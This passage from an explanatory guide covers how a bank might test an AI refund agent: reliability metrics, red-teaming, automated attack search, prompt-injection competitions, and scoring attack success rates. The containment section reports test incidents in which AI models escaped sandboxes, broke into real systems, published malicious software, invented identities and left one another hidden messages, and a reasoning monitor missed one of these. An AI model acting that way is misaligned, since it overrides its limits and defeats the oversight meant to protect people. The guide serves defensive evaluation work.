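| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matched its success | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were little better at telling which answers were wrong |
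| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how seriously | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The researchers measure the consistency of an agent's results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1 because the agent is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The researchers minimized the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but results still varied.

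Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with larger gains on the customer service tasks than on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the agent the bank buys may not be as erratic. The researchers also tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark, and they used an AI model to judge rule violations. Still, the bank could easily borrow their method by running 100 of its requests eight times each and rewriting another 100 in the words of a hurried or confused customer.

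### Comparing the agent with staff, then running it in parallel

A pass mark of 490 out of 500 may be too low if the bank's clerks get 497 right, or needlessly strict if they get 470. The clerks should decide the same requests under normal time pressure, and the bank should compare their errors, delays and costs with the product's. The comparison should include the simple web form if that is a realistic alternative.

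Sometimes an accurate product adds little because people already do the job in time. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked whether the second version of Epic's sepsis model flagged sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They dated clinicians' suspicion from the first order for antibiotics or certain laboratory tests. When the model correctly predicted sepsis, its typical lead ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another. The study did not measure whether the extra time saved lives.

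The last step is to run the agent on live requests without letting it act. Tufts Medicine, the hospital network that Tuttle and colleagues studied, ran Epic's model in "silent" mode, hiding its scores from clinicians. This matters because an alert can change the result it is supposed to predict. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers who define sepsis partly by those orders may then count a case they would otherwise have missed. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, since their hospitals were already using the alerts.

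At the bank, the agent would record its decision on each request while clerks worked as usual, and a senior clerk would review every disagreement and some of the agreements. Running this test for a month would cover payday and the end of the billing cycle, and would test the live connections to the account database. But customers would be replying to the clerks, so the bank would not learn how they respond to the agent's questions or refusals. The bank could then let the agent talk to a small share of customers, with staff approving each decision, and later allow refunds of up to $20 before raising the limit to $200. It should choose in advance the error rate at which it will stop using the agent, and keep enough clerks on duty to take over the same day.

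## How an adversarial test is run

An agent that passes the acceptance test has handled ordinary refund requests well, but the bank still doesn't know how the agent will respond to a customer who sets out to cheat. To learn that, the bank has to find people who will try. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed red-teaming exercises and concluded that presenting them as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They offer a set of questions to guide future exercises. The bank should likewise write down what its testers are trying to do, what they may use and when they will stop.

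### Planning the test

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm a failure could cause and work back to how someone might cause it. Testers who start with a favourite attack may show that it works without learning anything the buyer cares about.

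Microsoft's threat models describe the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. That person may mean no harm, since ordinary users can trigger a failure by accident. Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI experts overlook insiders. The bank's list of goals might look like this invented example.

| Attack goal | Who might cause it | What they can reach | Evidence of success |
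|---|---|---|---|
| Get a refund that the policy forbids | A dishonest customer | Chat window, file upload | The test payment system records the refund |
| See another customer's details | A dishonest customer | Chat window, file upload | The log shows that the agent opened the other account |
| Divert an honest customer's refund | A fraudster with no account at the bank | An invoice that the customer forwards | The refund goes to an account the customer did not choose |
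| Get a promise the policy does not contain | A confused, honest customer | Chat window | The reply contains the promise |
| Raise the refund limit | A dishonest employee | Settings page | The limit changes without a second person's approval |

Each goal is an event that someone can confirm from a record. With a vaguer goal, such as "make the agent misbehave", the testers and the software company could disagree about whether a rude reply counted.

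The bank then decides how much access to give the testers. A real attacker may have months, while the testers have perhaps two weeks, so the bank can reasonably save them time by sharing the agent's instructions and logs. The report should state which attacks depended on this information, because an outsider would find those harder. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed with the software company's filter off and 28 succeed with it on, the filter adds very little protection.

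The rules of the test list the actions the testers may take. For example, the rules may require testers to use only invented customers and a payment system that moves no money, and forbid them to contact real customers or overload the service. If testers come across real customer data, they stop and report it. The rules also name someone who can halt the test at any hour.

Finally, the bank sets a budget. Suppose it pays two testers $1,500 a day each for ten days, or $30,000, and adds 2,000 automated attempts at each of the four goals that involve talking to the agent. At five cents an attempt, those 8,000 attempts would cost $400, not counting the time to set them up. The report should state the budget because an attack that works once in a hundred tries will probably go unnoticed if a tester tries it only ten times.

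### Why the whole product is tested

A weakness may be in the software around the language model. Microsoft's testers examined an application that used generative AI to process video and found an outdated software component, which they would have missed if they had only sent prompts to the model. An attacker could have reached the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The product's owners updated the component and isolated it from the network.

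Testing the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is, because the product's filters may block an attack that works on the bare model. The surrounding software can make a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

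Permissions determine how much damage a misled model can do. Suppose the software company lets the agent open any account but instructs it to open only the customer's own. The bank then relies on the model to resist persuasion. If the database instead blocks every account except the logged-in customer's, even a completely misled agent cannot reveal a stranger's balance. The two products could run on the same model and give the same replies in an ordinary conversation.

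Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. The bank can test the rest of the product on that assumption. A tester sends a forbidden refund order to the test payment system, exactly as the agent would if someone had misled it, and checks whether anything stops the payment. This takes a few minutes and requires no skill at persuading the model. If the order goes through, the bank knows that the model is its only protection against false refunds.

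### Making attempts and recording them

Testers usually do well to start with simple methods. Some mathematical techniques use a model's internal workings to search for effective inputs, but they need access that most commercial products don't provide. Microsoft's team found that basic techniques often work just as well, and real attackers also tend to prefer them. The bank's testers might begin by asking the agent outright for a forbidden refund. They would then change the wording, the language, the order of their requests and the place where a request appears, such as a message or an attached document. They would use the agent's replies to decide what to try next.

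When an attempt succeeds, the tester repeats it from a fresh start, perhaps ten times, to see how often it works. The tester also restores the test accounts each time, because a refund left over from an earlier attempt could change the agent's decision.

For each attempt, testers should record the time, the agent and model versions, the settings, and the agent's log of messages, accounts and payments. They should record failed attempts too, so that readers can tell five successes in 20 attempts from five in 8,000. Complete records also let others repeat the attack, as the software company will want to do before it accepts the finding.

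### Rating the findings and reporting them

An attack's severity depends on how often it works, what harm it does, who could cause that harm and whether the bank could undo it. The attack that works most often in these invented findings is the least severe.

| Finding | Successful repeats | Who could do it | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals another customer's address | 1 of 10 | Any customer | The bank cannot take the address back | Critical |
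| Agent pays a forbidden refund | 3 of 10 | Any customer | The bank loses up to $200 each time | High |
| Agent swears after long provocation | 9 of 10 | A customer who is trying to make it swear | Mild embarrassment | Low |

Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade an ordinary security flaw, but people disagree about what counts as harmful text. They therefore recommend a detailed policy that defines it. The bank should write this policy, like the pass marks for the acceptance test, before anyone sees a result.

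The report should begin with the date, the product version and the limits of the test, because CSET describes red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions. It should then list the goals, the attempts, the findings and the steps for repeating each successful attack. The bank should restrict access to those steps until someone has fixed the weakness.

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, set priorities, fix problems and check that the fixes cause no new ones. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. The bank's work is split between companies, so every finding needs a named owner. For instance, the software company can change its filter, but only the bank can lower its own refund limit.

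### Expert testers

Red teaming for language models began with two papers from 2022. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* relied on people to find harmful outputs, while DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* automated the search. Most large programmes now combine both approaches.

People are particularly useful for deciding what to look for and for combining small weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers combined steps that would not have looked very serious individually. They used hand-written prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, make it produce code that ran those functions, and extract private data.

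Microsoft also uses people to judge results that need specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine and computer security. Its testers have played users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative, to see how a chatbot responded. A similar case for the bank is a relative writing to close a dead customer's account. An experienced refund clerk would recognise a bad answer that a security specialist might accept, so the bank's team should include both.

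Language is another reason to choose testers carefully. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training done only in English transferred surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that it would transfer equally well to languages with less training data. If many of the bank's customers write in such a language, the bank needs a tester who speaks it.

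Experts are expensive, and the choice of experts affects the findings. CSET warns that testers may not represent the users or attackers who matter, and that a team can have blind spots. For example, two security specialists might spend ten days on false refunds and never notice that the agent makes incorrect promises to confused customers.

### Automated search

Automated search usually works as a loop. A person specifies a goal, such as getting the agent to issue a forbidden refund. One model proposes an input, and the software sends it to the agent. A judge, often another model, examines the reply and the logs and scores the attempt. The first model then revises its input based on the score, and the loop continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

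Automated tests take little enough effort to repeat for every goal, language and product version. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool for automating these tests, after manual testing became impractical for its growing number of products. Testers can also automatically run the same input many times to estimate how often it succeeds.

The loop searches only for the goals it has been given. If nobody lists the diverted refund, 8,000 attempts may contain no information about it. If the judge is unreliable, the proposing model can learn to produce conversations that score highly without any refund taking place. The bank can largely avoid this by having the test payment system confirm each success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliably in specialised fields.

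Microsoft's team made its argument for human testers in January 2025, and automation has improved since. In December 2025, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at penetration testing, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells AI security services, and breaking into a network is a different task from misleading a refund agent. Still, a bank planning its test today should expect automation to do more of the inventive work than Microsoft's team described.

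### Public competitions

A competition brings in many more people. Gray Swan ran one on its website from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from AISI, the British government's testing institute, and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, clear goals and criteria for success. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave quick decisions, and human experts reviewed appeals.

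Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model break its rules. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, not counting the cost of the website, the models and the staff. Each combination of model and scenario received an average of about 1,860 attempts, far more than two hired testers could make by hand.

The results give the bank good reason to test attached documents as well as chat messages. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a false refund, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison.

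The organisers also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that defeated the more resistant models tended to defeat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks as a benchmark. With one try per scenario, these attacks made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten tries they did so in nearly 100% for most models. A newcomer would not do as well, because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked, although real attackers can also copy what has worked for others.

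A successor required participants to take control of an agent without its user noticing, as Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. This condition is especially relevant to the diverted refund, because an honest customer of the bank might forward an invoice and receive a normal reply while the money went elsewhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

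The 2026 figures do not show that agents became safer after 2025, because the models, scenarios and conditions for success were all different. Developers have also released newer models since. Gray Swan now repeats the competition, most recently in June, July and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on commercial agent products. That contest is closer to the bank's situation than a simulated shop or office is.

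| Method | Cost | Coverage | Tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | High for each attempt; $30,000 in the bank's invented plan | Perhaps a few hundred carefully chosen attempts | Combined weaknesses, unlisted harms, failures that only a specialist would recognise |
| Automated search | Set-up time, then often cents for each attempt | Thousands of variations on specified goals | Wordings that work occasionally, old weaknesses that return after an update |
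| Public competition | Prizes, a website and judging; prizes alone were $171,800 in 2025 | Hundreds or thousands of people, usually on shared scenarios | Unexpected approaches, attacks that work on several models |

One bank could hardly justify running a competition to test one refund agent. Instead, its experts could spend three days exploring the product and writing goals, run the automated search on them overnight, and use the remaining days to investigate the results. The bank could also use the environment from the later competition, which Gray Swan has published together with 95 attacks that worked on an openly available Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Those attacks would make an easy first test, and an agent that failed it would need work before the bank paid for a harder one.

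### Keeping the test contained

Containment means arranging a test so that nothing the testers or the AI systems do can affect anyone outside it. In the summer of 2026, several developers and evaluators disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. The testers had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would do such things in ordinary use, but much better evidence of how containment fails.

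| Tester | Internet access during the test | What the models did | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, apart from an internal service that supplied software | Got out through unknown flaws in that service and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research network | A security alert on July 19, six days after the main Hugging Face intrusion |
| Anthropic, using an outside firm's environment | Open by mistake | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents | Searches of old records; one incident dated from January |
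| AISI | Open on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | A security alert on July 28, three days after the activity began |

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The software service failed in early July, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents found another way out the next day. The people leading the response had not understood that the agents had also been using the service to leave one another messages.

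Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, left the models with internet access when they had been told they had none. They therefore did not need to break out of the test environment to reach the internet. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what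 their developers intend.

Anthropic later revised its explanation after a fuller assessment, in which it reran parts of the records with stronger clues that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The revision deserves some weight because it is less flattering to the company than the original. The open connection is no less important, since Anthropic also believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

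Irregular's tests were also involved in incidents at other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one in which Irregular inadvertently gave a model internet access. According to a news report quoted by Willison, Google confirmed three intrusions in tests Irregular ran in May and said its model had stopped each time after determining that the systems were real. A testing firm with several large clients can repeat one mistake across all of them, so a bank should check even a well-known evaluator's containment.

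AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

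Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The testers check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model look for a way out under close supervision. They also confirm that each task can be solved. Their instructions state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits. AISI is making similar changes and will require a reason for any internet access.

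Anthropic does not apply these rules to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, and the bank's test is far less dangerous than a hacking exercise. But the automated search includes a model set up to keep trying to defeat a system, so the bank should let that model connect only to the test copy of the agent, with no access to email, the live database or the internet. Before the first attempt, the bank and the software company should each send a harmless refund through the test copy and confirm that no real money moves, since each might otherwise assume the other had checked.

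Monitoring should cover a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which examines that reasoning, would have missed the malicious package because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. For the bank, an alert when the test copy contacts the live payment system is more reliable than a model's assessment of whether the conversation looks safe.

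The rule about solvable tasks is harder to follow. In a hacking exercise, the organisers can plant a solution, but nobody knows beforehand whether the refund agent can be misled, and a well-built agent may make some of the goals impossible. The test must therefore allow the attacking model to fail. The bank can give it a fixed number of attempts, tell it that reporting no success is a valid result, and have the software end the run after the last attempt.

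## How attacks are scored and compared

After the adversarial test, the bank has a record of about 8,000 automated attempts to attack the refund agent. Managers will want a single figure they can compare with the ones rival vendors advertise. The usual figure is the attack success rate. Two honest testers can report very different rates for the same agent because they may count different things, allow different numbers of tries or use different judges.

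### Attempts and goals

Testers can calculate the attack success rate per attempt or per goal, counting a goal as reached if any try succeeds. A per-goal rate means little unless they also report how many tries they allowed for each goal. It better reflects the risk from a fraudster who can keep trying for hours, while the per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from a customer who tries once and gives up.

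If each of a fraudster's tries at a forbidden refund has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The fraudster therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. For n tries that each have a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance on each try | 10 tries | 200 tries | 1,000 tries |
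|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the agent in the middle row as resisting 99.5% of attacks.

Attempts are rarely independent, and some goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose testers attack two agents 200 times on each of 200 goals, and the attack success rate is 0.5% per attempt for both. The first agent has an independent 0.5% chance of failing on each attempt, so the testers reach about 127 goals. The second fails on every attempt at one goal and never on the rest, so they reach only that goal, and the bank could fix the agent by blocking a single action. The bank therefore needs the success rate per attempt, the success rate per goal and the results for each goal.

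*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports a similar effect in real models subjected to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers gave older Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 settings that varied how randomly the model chose its words, and collected 49 responses per request at each setting. At nearly every setting, about 20% of requests succeeded on a single try. When the researchers counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses complied, the success rate rose with the randomness. More randomness had given many requests a small chance of working, which hardly changed the single-try average but made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

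### What has to match

The bank might receive these two invented claims from vendors on its shortlist.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 2% | 30% |
| What the vendor counted | Attempts | Goals reached within 100 tries |
| Goals | Mostly rude or off-topic replies | False refunds and leaked account details |
| Attackers | Staff with a public list of known attacks | Professional testers who had read the agent's instructions |
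| Settings | All filters on | All filters off |
| Judge | A model that read the replies | The log of a test payment system |

The bank can't tell from these results which agent is safer, because nobody has put vendor A's agent through the same test as vendor B's. Vendor B's reported rate is fifteen times vendor A's, but it counts goals reached within 100 tries. If those tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had only about a 0.36% chance of success, less than a fifth of vendor A's rate. Vendor B also used stronger attackers against a less protected product. To compare the agents, the bank would have to test both itself, with the same goals, testers, number of tries and judge, and with each product set up as customers would use it.

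Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, which doctors would not accept however many patients took part. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), they concluded that red-team tests rarely meet these conditions. Small tests also produce imprecise rates, even when everything else matches.

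Some published comparisons give one attack far more tries than another. In one paper, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, against the same model. The new method got 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older method got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each with randomness set very high. This succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that another team had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a vendor that claims to have used "sophisticated attacks" should be able to show that they work better than sending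 the plain request repeatedly.

The choice of goals can also distort the success rate. One set of 160 requests, all supposed to break AI companies' rules, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The set's ten political requests had produced success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues read those ten, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Vendors can also choose goals that lower the rate. For example, asking the refund agent for $1 million would fail every time if the payment system rejects anything over $200.

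Naming the model that carried out an attack is not enough to describe the attacker's skill. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a very small language model look for nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. With hand-built tools around the model, the system found all nine, but without those tools the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. A vendor that says only that it attacked its agent "with a leading model" therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

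The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer choosing the safer model would have picked Haiku based on the first judge's scores and Sonnet based on ChatGPT's.

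### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it counts as failures. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judges with human labels. It reports the rate of false successes separately because these errors directly inflate the attack success rate.

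The observed rate combines correctly counted successes with wrongly counted failures:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it labels 8% of attack attempts as successes. The true success rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5%. In 1,000 attempts, roughly 35 succeeded, and the judge correctly labeled 32 of them. It also labeled 48 of the 965 failures as successes, for a total of 80. When real successes are rare, even a judge that is right about 95% of failures can produce more false successes than true ones.

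The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It would be 1.2% if the specificity were 0.93, and 5.7% if it were 0.97. An observed rate of 4% with a specificity of 0.95 would give a negative corrected rate, which means that chance affected the result or the specificity is wrong for this test. The bank can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of its own transcripts without seeing the judge's decisions. With only 80 claimed successes, it may be simpler for staff to read them all, along with a random sample of the claimed failures.

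A judge's specificity measured on one product may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other. Judges' errors also vary between systems in practice. One research team noticed that its judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team's judge counted responses as successful attacks when they contained only an end-of-text marker. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

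The formula suits rates per attempt. Counting by goal can make the judge's errors much worse, because a single false success is enough to count the whole goal as a success for the attacker. If the errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 will mark at least one of 50 failed attempts as a success 92% of the time, so an agent that resisted every attempt could appear to fail on 92% of goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this as a form of "judge-hacking", in which an attack method does well by generating so many candidates that false successes accumulate. Other methods hack the judge by searching directly for whatever it scores highly. According to the paper, a new attack with a higher success rate may only be better at exploiting the judge.

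The bank can check its logs to see whether a refund or an account lookup took place, but it needs a judge to compare the agent's words with the policy and identify invented promises. It also needs a rule for partial successes, such as when an agent looks up a stranger's account but reveals nothing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts partial successes as successes. The bank should probably do the same for account lookups, because the next customer may get the agent to reveal what it found.

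### Compliance and actual harm

Riegler and colleagues measured how far a judge model's count of successful attacks can differ from the number of harmful responses. They attacked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with five copies of a small language model, making 225 attempts on each. The attackers tried to obtain a phishing email, instructions for making explosives, and help breaking into a computer. Each target model judged the other's responses. One of the researchers then read every response the judge counted as a success and kept only those with specific, usable means of causing harm. The researchers call the share of attempts that passed this check the effective harm rate.

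| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Successes according to the judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Successes after a person read them | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

GPT-4o, as judge, had often given Claude credit for well-organised refusals. Part of the gap arose because the judge scored how fully the model engaged with the request, while the human reader looked for usable harm. The 40% was therefore very misleading as a measure of danger. If none of Claude's unread responses was harmful either, the judge's specificity on Claude was only 60%. Applying the correction with the earlier example's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 would not have improved the estimate, since it would have left Claude's rate at about 41%.

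One person read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can test whether a second reader would agree. The researchers therefore also ran three automated graders with a published scoring rubric. One rated 42.7% of GPT-4o's responses and 11.6% of Claude's as harmful, and another rated 44.0% and 4.9% as harmful. The study covered only three tasks, and developers have since replaced both models.

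The third grader, an Anthropic model, gave harmful-response rates of 13.6% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Claude, but it declined to score 41 of GPT-4o's responses and 10 of Claude's. Even if all 41 were harmful, its rate for GPT-4o would rise only to about 29%. All the graders ranked the same model as safer, but their rates for GPT-4o varied widely. A bank could reasonably use such a test to rank two products without trusting the rates.

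Judge models with their own safeguards may refuse to grade the worst responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* therefore uses one without them. Judges can also respond to tone rather than substance. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which model judges still labelled most responses as successful jailbreaks after researchers had removed all the factual content and left only a malicious tone.

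For the refund agent, the equivalent of effective harm is money leaving the bank or information reaching the wrong person. Suppose the agent writes "I have refunded your $200" but makes no payment. A judge that reads only the reply would count this as a successful theft, but the bank's actual problem would be a false promise to a customer, which needs a different fix.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

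A fixed test sends the same prepared attacks to every product. It is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and it shows whether a new version resists those attacks less well than the last one. But a vendor may have trained its agent on the published attacks or added their wording to a filter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes earlier work showing that a model's safety often doesn't carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure. A product may therefore score well on a fixed test because it was prepared for those particular attacks.

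In the study by Riegler and colleagues, the attackers were small models that adapted over 15 rounds by sharing their successful attacks, then combining and altering the best ones. Against GPT-4o, the success rate according to the judge averaged 33.3% in the first two rounds and 65.8% in the last eight. Some of that rise may be judge-hacking, because the attackers kept whatever scored well. Still, a tester who stopped after two rounds would have reported about half the later rate.

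In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attackers had defeated most of a dozen published defences. Based on its own earlier experiments, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also advises that evaluations of agent hijacking (prompt injection through data that an agent reads) need to be adaptive, even when new systems can already resist known attacks.

The difference can change which product looks safest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tests a Chinese model with published weights by having it work as an agent in a simulated office, with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI began with 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, malicious task and type of document, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another, so that lucky results in the first set could not inflate the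 final rate. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which is the best possible result on these attacks alone.

CAISI then used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other models with published weights, but fewer than the closed American models. A bank that had looked only at the public attacks would have missed the American models' advantage. However, the search results have a narrower basis than the public-attack results, since they come from five runs on one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

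Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the result depends on the attacker's ability and budget. If the bank's two testers spend their first week on vendor A's agent and their second on vendor B's, they may do better against B because they have had practice. To avoid this, the testers could start with different products and swap halfway. The bank should also record how many goals they have reached after 10, 50 and 200 tries, since one agent may be better at resisting casual attackers and another may hold out longer against persistent ones. After the purchase, the bank can add the successful attacks to a fixed set and run that set after every update.

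### Published comparisons

Government comparisons can help a bank draw up a shortlist, especially if the bank knows which model each agent uses. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since renamed it and given it a page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared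 with 8% for the American models.

The jailbreak figures are more useful than the ratio because they show absolute rates. An agent that is 12 times as likely as another to obey a fraudster might do so 12% of the time against the other's 1%, or 96% against 8%. The bank might accept a 12% rate with a low refund limit but could hardly accept 96%.

CAISI also had a political assignment from the White House to evaluate Chinese models, and the press release quotes the Commerce Secretary's conclusion that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a difference between 94% and 8% is too large for a slightly unfair set-up to explain. But the political context gives a bank reason to read the methods before relying on a smaller gap.

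TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models on its own computers, not through the vendors' services. That can be true only of the models with published weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A software company that uses DeepSeek through a hosted service might get better or worse results, depending on the filters the host adds.

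In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the security tests on American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including separate filters where the developer uses them. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other models with published weights without added safeguards, as if a company had just downloaded and run them. This is a fair comparison of what a buyer gets by default, but a poor guide to the security of an agent whose builder has added filters to GLM-5.2. CAISI also warns that tests through hosted services may give different results.

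Its warning that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model matters less for the bank, because the likely attacker is a customer using a chat window, who cannot alter the model's weights. The software company could alter them, so the bank should ask whether it has.

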